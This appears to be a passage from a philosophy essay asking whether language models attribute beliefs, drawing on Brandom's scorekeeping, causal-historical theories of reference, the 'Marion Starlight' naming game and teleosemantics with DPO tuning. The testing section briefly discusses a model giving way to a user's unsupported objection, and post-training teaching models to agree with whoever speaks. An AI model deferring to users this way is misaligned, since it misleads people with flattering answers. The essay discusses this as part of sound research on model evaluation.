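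The last column also depends on what Anna wants. Carol expects Anna to open the drawer because Anna intends to find her keys and thinks they are there. Brandom treats an intention like this as a practical commitment.

One objection is that people don't always believe what they are committed to. Suppose Anna has found her keys in her bag but tells Ben that they are in the drawer. Ben can hold her to that claim, but she doesn't believe it, and she will look in the bag when she needs them. People are also committed to consequences they haven't noticed. Suppose instead that Anna believes her keys are in the desk drawer, and knows that removal men took the desk away in their van this morning. She is committed to the claim that her keys are in the van, but she may still walk to where the desk used to be.

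Brandom distinguishes the commitments people acknowledge from those that follow from what they acknowledge. Acknowledged commitments are closer to beliefs in the ordinary sense. To predict what Anna will do, Carol has to separate the two kinds. When Anna lies, Carol must judge what Anna acknowledges from her actions as well as her words. So a model that recorded only who had asserted what would not be tracking beliefs.

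### "Believes that" and "believes of"

Carol can describe Anna's mistake in two ways. She can say "Anna believes that the keys are in the drawer", which uses terms Anna would accept. Or she can say "Anna believes of the empty drawer that it holds her keys". Anna would not say "The empty drawer holds my keys", because "empty" is Carol's description.

Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Brandom thinks that both can describe the same belief and that they differ in who is responsible for the words, though others have thought that they describe two kinds of belief. In the *de re* report, Carol vouches for the description after "of" and attributes to Anna only the claim that the drawer holds her keys. The sentence therefore records commitments of both Carol and Anna. This division of responsibility also helps explain why swapping names after "thinks that"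 can turn a true report into a false one, since the new name may be one that only the speaker would accept.

*De re* reports let people use information from someone who knows less than they do. Suppose Anna tells Carol that her spare key is in the blue flowerpot, and Carol knows that Ben has taken that pot to the dump. Carol can tell Ben, "Anna believes of the pot you took to the dump that it holds her spare key." Ben now knows where to look, even if he never noticed the pot's colour. Carol has to combine Anna's claim with a fact Anna doesn't know, without treating that fact as one of Anna's beliefs. A model that could do the same with unfamiliar stories would be doing more than following a rule against swapping names.

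### Perception and action

Brandom thinks that meaning requires more than inferences between sentences. A speaker must also be able to say "The drawer is empty" because she sees that it is, and to reach into the bag because she accepts that her keys are there. He calls his position strong inferentialism, and calls the view that does not require these abilities hyper-inferentialism. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that a model trained only on language may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, whereas a model that also takes in images could fit the strong version.

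One reply is that a scorekeeper has to understand *other* people's perceptions and actions, and text describes these. A model can infer from "Anna opened the drawer and stared into it" that she no longer thinks her keys are there, without looking into any drawers itself. Brandom also allows that some concepts have no direct use in observation, and the concept of a thought starts out as one of these in Sellars's myth. But Brandom makes this allowance for people whose language also contains words they apply by looking, and a text-only model has no such words. The reply therefore works better for "thinks" than for "keys", and the model would still need some connection to keys, perhaps through the people who wrote its training text.

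Another reply is to defend hyper-inferentialism. A strong inferentialist might give the rule that people may assert "The drawer is empty" when they see that the drawer is empty. The theory then seems circular, because the rule describes what they see using the content it was supposed to explain. Strong inferentialists can try to avoid this by describing the perception physically, as a reliable response to light from the drawer. If that works, hyper-inferentialism loses one of its main attractions.

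Lack of perception also creates a practical problem. Arai and Tsugawa point out that if someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training data, the model would probably accept it. Similarly, a model trained on stories in which absent people always know where their things are would learn to predict "bag". A person who grew up with the same stories could discover the error by watching someone search the wrong drawer. The text-only model has no independent check on what it learns about people, although what it learns from ordinary text may well be right.

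### Answering for a claim

Brandom's scorekeepers make claims of their own and have to answer for them. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses this idea to argue that language models don't keep score at all. When a person talks to a model, only the person decides whether an output is correct, and only people bear responsibility for acting on it. The output has no standing unless someone takes it up. Fenoglio holds that better models wouldn't change this, because undertaking a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop accepting your word, and no behaviour could show that a system is in that position.

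Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, likewise grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but calls this a simulation of assertion. On this view, chatbots conform to patterns in how people use language but don't follow the norms behind those patterns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue instead that outputs need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions.

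Arai and Tsugawa think post-training can supply some of the missing norms. They regard a bad rating from a human evaluator as a kind of sanction. This comparison is rather weak, because a person who objects to Anna's claim gives her a chance to defend it, while a rating only changes the model's parameters. A model that has only been pre-trained on text doesn't even receive ratings.

A better reply separates answering for one's own claims from representing someone else's. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. Suppose a court does so by licensing one copy of a model as an expert witness, so that lawyers can challenge its testimony and a judge can revoke its licence, while an identical copy runs on a computer that nobody monitors. The first copy could then attribute a belief to Anna and the second could not, although both handled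 the keys story in the same way. That may be a sensible view of whose testimony counts, but it is much less plausible as a view of which copy represents Anna as mistaken.

Fenoglio could accept this result, much as Dennett accepts that moving a vending machine to Panama can change what its states are about. But the same difficulty arises for people. A spy who secretly watches Anna and reports to no one can still realise that Anna is about to look in the wrong place. The spy presumably learned to do this among people who held her to account. But if that is what matters, the spy's history counts rather than her present position, and critics would have to explain why a model's training is the wrong sort of history.

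Using Brandom against language models also changes the grounding objection. Searle thinks each person's mind has its own content regardless of what others do, whereas Brandom locates original intentionality in the practices of a community. On Brandom's view, even Anna's thoughts have content partly because people treat one another as answerable for what they say. A critic who follows him therefore can't object to a model's content merely because it depends on others, and has to argue instead that the model isn't a member of the community.

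### Different beliefs and shared meanings

If the meaning of a word depends on all the inferences people make with it, perhaps no two people mean quite the same thing by it. Suppose Anna hears that her keys are in Ben's bag and infers that they are safe. Carol, who knows the bag has a hole, infers that they may be in the street. If this difference changes what each of them means by "bag", Carol can't use her own word to say what Anna believes. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this a standard objection to inferential-role semantics, which they called a form of holism. The problem seems worse for a text-only model, because it lacks the connections people make by seeing and handling bags.

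Piantadosi and Hill's remarks about water suggest that similar meanings may be enough, since people could talk about water before and after they learned its chemistry. But if no part of a word's role is exactly the same for two people, it isn't clear what makes the two roles similar.

Brandom answers that communication doesn't require people to make the same inferences. Carol has to work out what a claim commits Anna to, given Anna's other beliefs, and what follows from it given Carol's own. She can then say "Anna believes of the bag with the hole in it that it is a safe place for her keys." Scorekeeping is therefore meant to handle differences in belief. But Carol does need to know that she and Anna are talking about the same bag. Within a story, a reader can track the bag from one mention to the next, but when the bag is real, something must also connect the word to it.

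Fodor and Lepore raise a related objection about how meanings combine. As Arai and Tsugawa explain it, someone may infer that brown cows are dangerous, but danger is not part of the meaning of "brown" or of "cow". If it were part of the meaning of "brown cow", people couldn't work out the meaning of the phrase from the meanings of its words.

Arai and Tsugawa respond that the objection depends on separating what is true by meaning from what is true because of the facts, a distinction that W. V. Quine questioned. They add that both kinds of truth appear in a model's training text with nothing to tell them apart. But this doesn't show that there is no difference. Someone who denies that Anna is annoyed about her keys disagrees with us about Anna, whereas someone who says "Anna knows that the keys are in the drawer, but they aren't there" seems not to understand "knows".

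Whichever theory is right, a scorekeeper must be able to build new attributions from familiar parts. If Ben doesn't realise that Carol has told Anna about the bag, Carol should record that Ben thinks that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer. A model that handled only simple reports would have learned some common uses of "thinks" without learning how to keep score.

### Testing a scorekeeper

Earlier experiments test parts of this ability. When models in Suzgun and colleagues' study corrected a user instead of confirming the user's belief, they reported their own commitments when asked for the user's. The router that Steele and colleagues found seems to help models separate the two, but the stories they tested had very few changes. A fuller test would follow several people through a long conversation in which they challenge claims, retract them and learn new things.

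For example, Anna might say, "My keys are in the drawer, so I can lock up when I leave." Carol believes her and goes out. Ben then tells Anna that he moved the keys to his bag and that his sister has driven off with it. If Anna believes him, she should give up both the claim about the drawer and the conclusion that she can lock up. But if she remembers a spare key in her coat, she can keep the conclusion for a new reason. Carol has heard nothing since she left, so she should still think the keys are in the drawer. A model that updated everyone's beliefs to match the latest statement would get Carol wrong, and one that stuck to each person's last assertion would get Anna wrong if she only nodded when Ben told her.

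Good performance on a single question would not be enough, so the experimenter could ask where each person will look, what each would say, and whether each thinks that Anna can lock up. The answers should be consistent with each other and stay the same if the experimenter changes the wording or adds irrelevant conversation. Poibeau makes the related point in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims.

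The experimenter should also challenge the model's own answers. Suppose its answer is that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer, and a user objects that Anna saw Ben move them. If nothing in the story supports this, the model should point that out, since giving way would be deferring to the user. If the user instead adds to the story that Anna saw Ben in a mirror as he moved the keys, the model should change its answer, since keeping it would mean ignoring new information.

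Passing this test would be strong evidence that a model represents people as taking things to be true, whether or not they are true. Fenoglio and Sambrotta would still deny that the model had undertaken any commitments, since they reject behavioural evidence of commitment. A Searlean could say that the score sheet exists only for the people who interpret the model's states. Researchers would have to run the test on models such as OLMo before post-training to show what text alone can teach, with the conversations written out as stories for the model to continue. Post-training might teach a model to handle challenges well, or to agree with whoever is speaking.

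## The causal-historical reply: inheriting reference from earlier speakers

A scorekeeper who tracks what Anna and Carol say about a bag needs to know that they mean the same one. If two bags are exactly alike, the inferences people draw can't settle which of them a word is about. Causal-historical theories hold that the word's history settles this, because a word refers through a chain of uses that leads back to its referent, whatever the present speaker knows about it. Language models learned their words from people, so their words may belong to the same chains.

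### Referring without knowing

An older view explained a name's reference by the descriptions speakers associate with it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* recounts that Searle defended a version in 1958, on which "Aristotle" refers to the man who fits a loose collection of descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander". Saul Kripke argued against all such views in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when stating that belief, and says something false about him. Kripke suggested that people first give someone a name, and others then pick it up and pass it on. A later speaker who uses the name refers to the person who was first given it, even if she has forgotten where she heard it.

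Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. A person who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because earlier speakers used it for them, and because she relies on experts to tell the trees apart. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where a substance called XYZ looks and behaves just like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the substances the two communities had used it to talk about.

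Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to beliefs. In his best-known example, from 1979, a man with arthritis fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge argues that the man has a false belief about arthritis, since he relies on other speakers to settle what the word covers. If doctors in his community had also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same man with the same aches would have had a different belief, which might have been true.

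Putnam's ant example shows that a mark doesn't refer to someone just because it has the right shape. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. A passer-by may see Churchill in it, but the ant has had no contact with Churchill or with anyone who talks about him. The line would refer to nobody even if it spelled out his name.

### Luke, the ants and the model

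Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's words are more like a person's or more like tracks made by ants. They imagine a picnic where ants happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Kurt Gödel proved this, in 1931. Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read the sentence in a very short article. Apart from trivialities, such as that people call the man "Peano", everything Luke believes about him is true only of Gödel. Yet Luke's message is false, and it would be true if it were about Gödel, so Luke must have referred to Peano.

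Suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. According to the grounding objection, the model has only form, and form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model's inputs are forms with a history of use, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to that history. Luke has no access to it either, since he wrongly supposes that the name traces back to the person who discovered the proof.

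Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that this settles the matter, because Luke belongs to a community of speakers and a model may not. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", which a model can plausibly learn from text. It might also require an intention, plausibly an implicit one to use the word as the community does, which even a young child can have. Requiring an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs would be wrong, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. Luke has the implicit intention and ants don't, but models are a hard case that they leave open.

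Someone might think that intending to use a word as earlier speakers did requires theory of mind. If so, the causal-historical reply can't help to show that a model attributes beliefs, because one would have to show that the model has theory of mind before showing that its words inherit reference.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, thinks a name's causal history can't fix its reference without speakers' intentions. Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" starts a new chain of reference, even though earlier uses of the name caused the new one.

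Ostertag also argues that a word's history often connects it to more things than it refers to. H<sub>2</sub>O figures in the history of our word "water" and XYZ doesn't, which may explain why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But all that water contained oxygen, so the history connects the word to oxygen too, and something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. The same problem arises for "believes." When people first said what someone believed, that person was also disposed to act in certain ways, so the word's history connects it to those dispositions too.

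The oxygen argument is more of a problem for explaining how reference begins than how it passes to new users. Whatever made "water" refer to water and not to oxygen, early speakers evidently established that reference, and a model only needs to inherit it. The requirement that there be an intention at each link is a more serious problem, because it applies to every new user. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models had such intentions or if reference didn't depend on deferring to others, but he doubts that either is true.

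### The internalist rejoinder

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds and brains. They agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that people refer and words don't. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of data, but she suspects an intention only behind the message. Baggio and Murphy think that models lack communicative intentions, that neither a model nor its words can refer to Peano, and that readers can judge a model's sentences true or false only in relation to their own capacity for language.

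They also object that causal histories explain only a narrow class of words. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts. Other words depend on the speaker's situation, and it isn't clear what place a model could mean by "here" or whom by "us". "Believes" seems closer to "love" than to "Peano", so this objection applies to the most important word in the keys story. An externalist can reply that beliefs are as real as arthritis, and that people talked about them long before anyone had a good theory of them. But that reply needs an account of what beliefs are, which Kripke's picture of naming doesn't provide.

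Another of their objections is that models process tokens, which often aren't words. The software for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and English speakers have no practice of using "lessness". This objection is less convincing, because words on a printed page can refer even though the printer who set the type handled single letters, which refer to nothing.

Baggio and Murphy recognise that denying any connection between a model's output and the world would create a practical problem. Anyone who checks a model's biography of Peano for mistakes assumes that it is about Peano. They suggest that the model doesn't refer to anything, but that its output is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This fits what fact-checkers do. But it means the output is about something only by comparison with what people write, which is close to what Searle calls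 derived intentionality.

### Photocopiers and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) distinguish basic from derivative meaning in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning. The same words in a printed copy of her book have derivative meaning, because their meaning comes from what she wrote. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with basic meaning.

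Suppose a page falls out of the book and drifts into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy. So a printed word can refer even if nobody intended to produce it, as long as it has the right connection to an original that somebody did intend.

A photocopier only repeats sentences, whereas a language model writes new ones. To show that new sentences can also have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has had this thought before, but the sentence is meaningful and false. Its words come from people who used them, and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

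A program that drew words at random might also, very rarely, print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have its usual meaning, but the string as a whole would mean nothing because the order would be accidental. Grammatical order isn't enough either, as the sentence "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful because they depend on the *intelligibility* of its training text. A model trained on sensible text produces sensible text, but would presumably produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

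The causal-historical account fits bibliotechnism, the view that models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses. On this account, "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" is a meaningful sentence about a belief even when a model writes it for a completely new story. But the account doesn't credit the model with any mental states, so a critic who denies that models attribute beliefs can accept all of it.

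### Who is Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. They told it never to reveal who the person was, and the user would try to guess. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. But probably nobody had used it for him before, so it couldn't have inherited this reference from earlier uses.

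Somebody's intention might still fix what the name refers to, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in post-training.** Models without this training also seem to write meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could play the game too.
- **The model's creators.** The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to someone only in the chatbot's output.
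- **The user.** She may intend the name to refer to whoever the clues describe. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option for bibliotechnism. However, a reader can understand words that the wind has written in sand just as easily, so the account has to explain why those words refer to nothing.

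A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this to interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it, and assuming it is rational, explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be fairly simple and must predict what the system would do in other circumstances. A falling apple doesn't qualify, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. The hypothesis about Robespierre explains GPT-4's clues and predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have attitudes.

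The increase may be small. Suppose someone thinks interpretationism has a 20 percent chance of being true. She thinks the game raises the chance that models have attitudes from 50 to 80 percent if interpretationism is true, and leaves it at 5 percent if it is false. Her overall confidence that models have attitudes then rises from 14 to 20 percent.

A model's invention of a name is also weaker evidence of attitudes than it seems. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program could pick a biography of Robespierre and replace his name with a made-up one throughout. The new name would refer to him because of the descriptions around it, which have ordinary causal histories, and the program would need no intentions. Any evidence of attitudes must therefore come from how flexibly the model later uses the name.

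A researcher could test for an intention by checking whether the model has settled on a person before its clues single one out. Some clues would fit both Robespierre and Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him. The researcher could stop the game after a few such clues and run the rest of it many times. If Starlight turned out to be Robespierre in some runs and Saint-Just in others, nothing in the model had fixed whom the name stood for at the stopping point. Some current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one of these might write "Robespierre" there. The new name would then get its reference from an old one, as it does in the name-swapping program.

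Choosing clues to correct what the user wrongly thinks, without giving away the answer, would be better evidence that a model represents someone's belief than anything about the name "Marion Starlight". Suppose the user guesses Georges Danton, who also served on the committee but was guillotined in April 1794, months before the Thermidorian Reaction. A good player would respond with a clue about the date.

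### Dependence on an existing language

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that philosophers have been applying theories of mental content to models when they should be using theories of word meaning. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's internal states the functions that theories of mental content usually require. But a model's outputs are words, which normally get their meaning from a language that already exists.

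Grindrod illustrates this with Gareth Evans's account of names. For each name, a community maintains a body of information about the person it names. *Producers* can recognise that person and add new information. *Consumers* only use information the community already has. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", but people still use the name in the fullest sense. According to Grindrod, models are consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which practice they are using when two people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other things, such as how the conversation continues, might settle it instead.

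He also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, which holds that words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history of reproduction, whatever the speaker has in mind. The ant's track has no such history, but a model learns where people have found words useful and reproduces them accordingly, so its words belong to the same lineage as ours.

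This is a good reason to think that a model's sentences can have meaning in much the way ordinary speech does, and not only in the way a photocopy does. But Grindrod's argument sets aside whether the model has meaningful mental states. On Millikan's account, the function of the sentence "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" is to give a hearer a belief about Anna. The sentence can do that even if only the hearer, and not the model, attributes the belief to her, which is what a critic thinks happens.

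### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs have even this much meaning, because they think the conventions of a language never determine by themselves what someone has said. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Intuitively, what she said is still false, so her intention settled which sense of "bat" applied. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

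Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model produced these sentences without any relevant intention, there would be no fact about what the sentences expressed. Similarly, if a model ends a story about Anna and Carol with the belief report "She thinks her keys are in the drawer", it has attributed a belief to someone only if something determines who "she" is.

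The intentions they require can be unconscious. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what a speaker does. They argue that models lack such representations because tokens don't match the meaningful parts of language, and because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That last claim is true only of the first step in the computation. As Grindrod explains, a model then computes new vectors that depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and about money. Researchers could look for a similar difference in the vectors for "she". Suppose changing one of these vectors made the model continue the story with Carol, instead of Anna, searching for her keys. That vector would then play much of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to an intention. It might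 not be an intention, but it would weaken the argument that nothing in the model could settle who "she" is.

This wouldn't answer their broader point that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. That point resembles Newman's objection. An externalist will say that the history of the words rules out most of these interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who acquires a word from others must still intend to defer to them, as Kripke required.

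People keep a name's reference constant by intending to use it as others have. In 2025 Steffen Koch proposed that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since its developers built it to apply words as its training texts do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this, arguing that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which. On this view, a model doesn't inherit an author's reference, just as someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't adopt the authors' opinions. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of its training, which is weak evidence. The comparison with counting also leaves out how much a model may have to work out about a text to predict it.

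The essay proposes instead that a model's words refer because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and they succeeded. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. Their bank's computer sends "Message for SAMUEL", and the name refers to one of them although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" is likewise right or wrong because of what its makers designed it to do.

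Reference by design intention explains why people can check a model's claims, but it still has to account for the two teams that build the same model for different purposes. It doesn't answer the grounding objection, because content that a system gets from its designers' intentions is derived. The essay treats whether ChatGPT understands anything as irrelevant to whether its sentences are true.

### What a belief report inherits

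If Ben writes "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" about a real Anna, and the faulty photocopier copies his note, the words on the copy still refer to Anna, to believing and to a drawer. But the photocopier, like a diary, doesn't attribute a belief to her. A model's sentence could inherit reference in the same way without the model attributing a belief to anyone.

Burge's example suggests that even a speaker who has a mind can inherit reference to belief without understanding belief well. A three-year-old who sees Ben move the keys may say "Anna thinks they're in the bag". If she relies on adults for what "thinks" covers, as the man with arthritis relies on doctors, she has said something false about Anna's belief. Yet she may not be able to represent Anna as mistaken. Inheriting the word doesn't provide that ability, so a model that inherited the word might lack it too.

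The causal-historical reply therefore works best for the output sentence, where the grounding objection was already weakest. How much more it can contribute depends on whose belief is at issue.

### A character, a historical person and a user

The Anna of the original keys story is fictional, so the chain of uses of her name ends with the storyteller who made her up, and she has no mind that could have affected the text. "Drawer" is the right answer because the story implies it, given what people are generally like. Baggio and Murphy similarly say that readers can assess a science-fiction character's claims about electrons only within the world of the novel. A text-only model is at no special disadvantage here, but its success can only show that it knows what someone in Anna's position would think.

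"Columbus thought he had reached the Indies" is about a real man. The chain of uses of "Columbus" leads back to him, and his beliefs affected his letters, which later historians used. But speakers can inherit a name's reference along with false claims about its bearer. Nineteenth-century writers helped to spread the story that educated Europeans of Columbus's time thought the earth was flat, which few if any of them did. A model that repeats this story produces a false sentence about real people, even though the sentence matches what many people have written. Inherited reference therefore provides a standard of correctness other than the text, which the purely distributional account lacked. But this standard applies to the sentence whatever produced it, including a printing press.

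A user is different because her beliefs affect the text the model is processing. Suppose a real Anna tells her household's shared assistant that she is going home to fetch her keys from the drawer, and Ben has already told it that he put them in his bag. Anna's belief helped cause her message, which reaches the model without a storyteller or historian in between. The model doesn't need her name, because "you" refers to whoever it is answering. If it replies "You seem to think they're in the drawer, but Ben put them in his bag", her next message may show whether it was right about her belief. She might answer, for instance, that she knows about the bag and keeps a spare set in the drawer, which would show that it was wrong.

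This is possible even for a text-only model, because the messages arrive after training. Like the octopus on the telegraph cable, the model is more directly connected to the writer's beliefs than to the objects she writes about. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a model's text might have what H. P. Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, but say they can't work out what the text would mean in that sense. For a user's message, the user's state of mind is an obvious candidate.

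A direct causal connection to Anna isn't enough for a system to represent her beliefs. A mail server receives her message and a spam filter responds to its wording, but neither represents what she believes. Her message also depends on what she wants, and she might be lying. A model would have to use the message as evidence about her beliefs in particular, and keep them separate from other people's.

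The two Samuels could provide a test if they also shared an assistant account. In the morning, the father writes that he has left the car at the garage for repairs. In the afternoon, the son says he is home from university and asks how long the drive to the station will take. A model that treated every message as coming from one person might assume that he already knew about the car and had another one, whereas a model that tracked who believed what should tell him where the car is. If the model's internal states changed with what each Samuel had learned, the causal chain would give those states something to be about. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also ask whether learning had selected the states for carrying that information.

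## The argument that training gives a model content of its own

The mail server that delivers Anna's message doesn't represent what she believes. According to function-based theories of content, or teleosemantics, a language model that answers her would differ from the server if some of its states had the function of carrying information about her beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states functions of this general kind, and therefore content that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

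### Information, function and error

Every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire, so carrying information is too common to be enough for content. An account of content based on information alone also leaves no room for mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why with an example based on Jerry Fodor's work. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain brain state, and that a horse also causes it in poor light. We want to say that the state is about dogs and that the horse has produced an error. But if a state is about whatever causes it, the content of this one is "dog or badly lit horse", and the horse has produced no error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

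Function-based theories solve this problem by looking at why the state exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Pumping therefore explains why animals still have hearts, and on the selected-effects theory, that makes it the heart's function. A heart has failed if it doesn't pump, but not if it pumps silently. Learning can also give a state a function, by keeping whatever led to success during an individual's lifetime.

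On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information. They give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution kept these cells because their connection to real edges helped animals find their way around. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see a triangle whose sides are not there, and such cells may respond although there is no edge. Such a response is an error because the cells have failed to perform their function, whether or not anybody notices.

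How a system uses a state can help determine what the state is about. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on these theories, describes monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The first call is about leopards because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. By the same reasoning, what a state inside a language model is about would depend on how the rest of the computation uses it.

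### From the world to the model's states

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model easily meets the requirement about information, because people's dealings with the world shaped the text it learned from. Even word order reflects the world to some extent, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of the events.

The requirement about function is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's *proximate* function. They argue that a model can also have an *ultimate* function, which it performs by predicting tokens, much as a heart pumps blood by contracting. If the ultimate function is to describe the world correctly, the model can fail at it even when it produces a likely sentence.

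Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a form of post-training in which human judges compare two responses to the same prompt. In their example, the judges consider only which response contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and developers use a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each comparison, DPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase

σ(β[log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

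Here w is the response the judges preferred and l is the one they rejected. p₀ is a response's probability before tuning, and p is its probability now. β is a constant the developers choose, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model initially gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. The judges prefer "Canberra". Before tuning, both fractions equal 1, so the expression equals σ(0), or 0.5. If tuning raises "Canberra" to 0.6 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.2, the fraction for "Canberra" becomes 2 and the fraction for "Sydney" becomes 1/3. With β set to 1, the expression rises to σ(log 6), or about 0.86.

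A model tuned on one question might learn only to say "Canberra", but tuning on many questions should strengthen internal states that help it give true answers. Suppose one of these states carries information about which city is a country's capital. If tuning strengthens the state because this information leads to true answers, carrying it becomes the state's function. When the state later leads the model to name the wrong capital, the state has failed at that function and misrepresented the world.

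A model that often makes things up can therefore still have states with content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that other common aims of preference tuning, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, also depend on the world, but that factual accuracy is the clearest case.

Grindrod objects that such tuning can't be what gives a model content, because it contributes too little to the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content depends little on how impressive the system is, since even very simple animals can have states with content.

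They also deny that a robot body automatically helps. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the model's states gain no content from the robot. RT-2, by contrast, is itself a model trained to control a robot, and that training could select states for carrying information about objects the robot handles.

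### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They argue that possible descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions.

The keys story illustrates this. If Ben moves the keys from one of ten places to another, there are 90 possible moves, and 180 situations once we include whether Anna sees him. If people can tell each version in a thousand ways, there are 180,000 possible texts. A model that memorised them all would need to store 180,000 items and would still fail on a new wording. A model that worked out where the keys started, where they ended up and whether Anna saw the move would need to distinguish only 180 situations, though it would also have to learn how texts describe them.

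Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence that models do something like this comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves from transcripts of games, without showing it the board or the rules. It developed internal states that encoded the board position. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in these states that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

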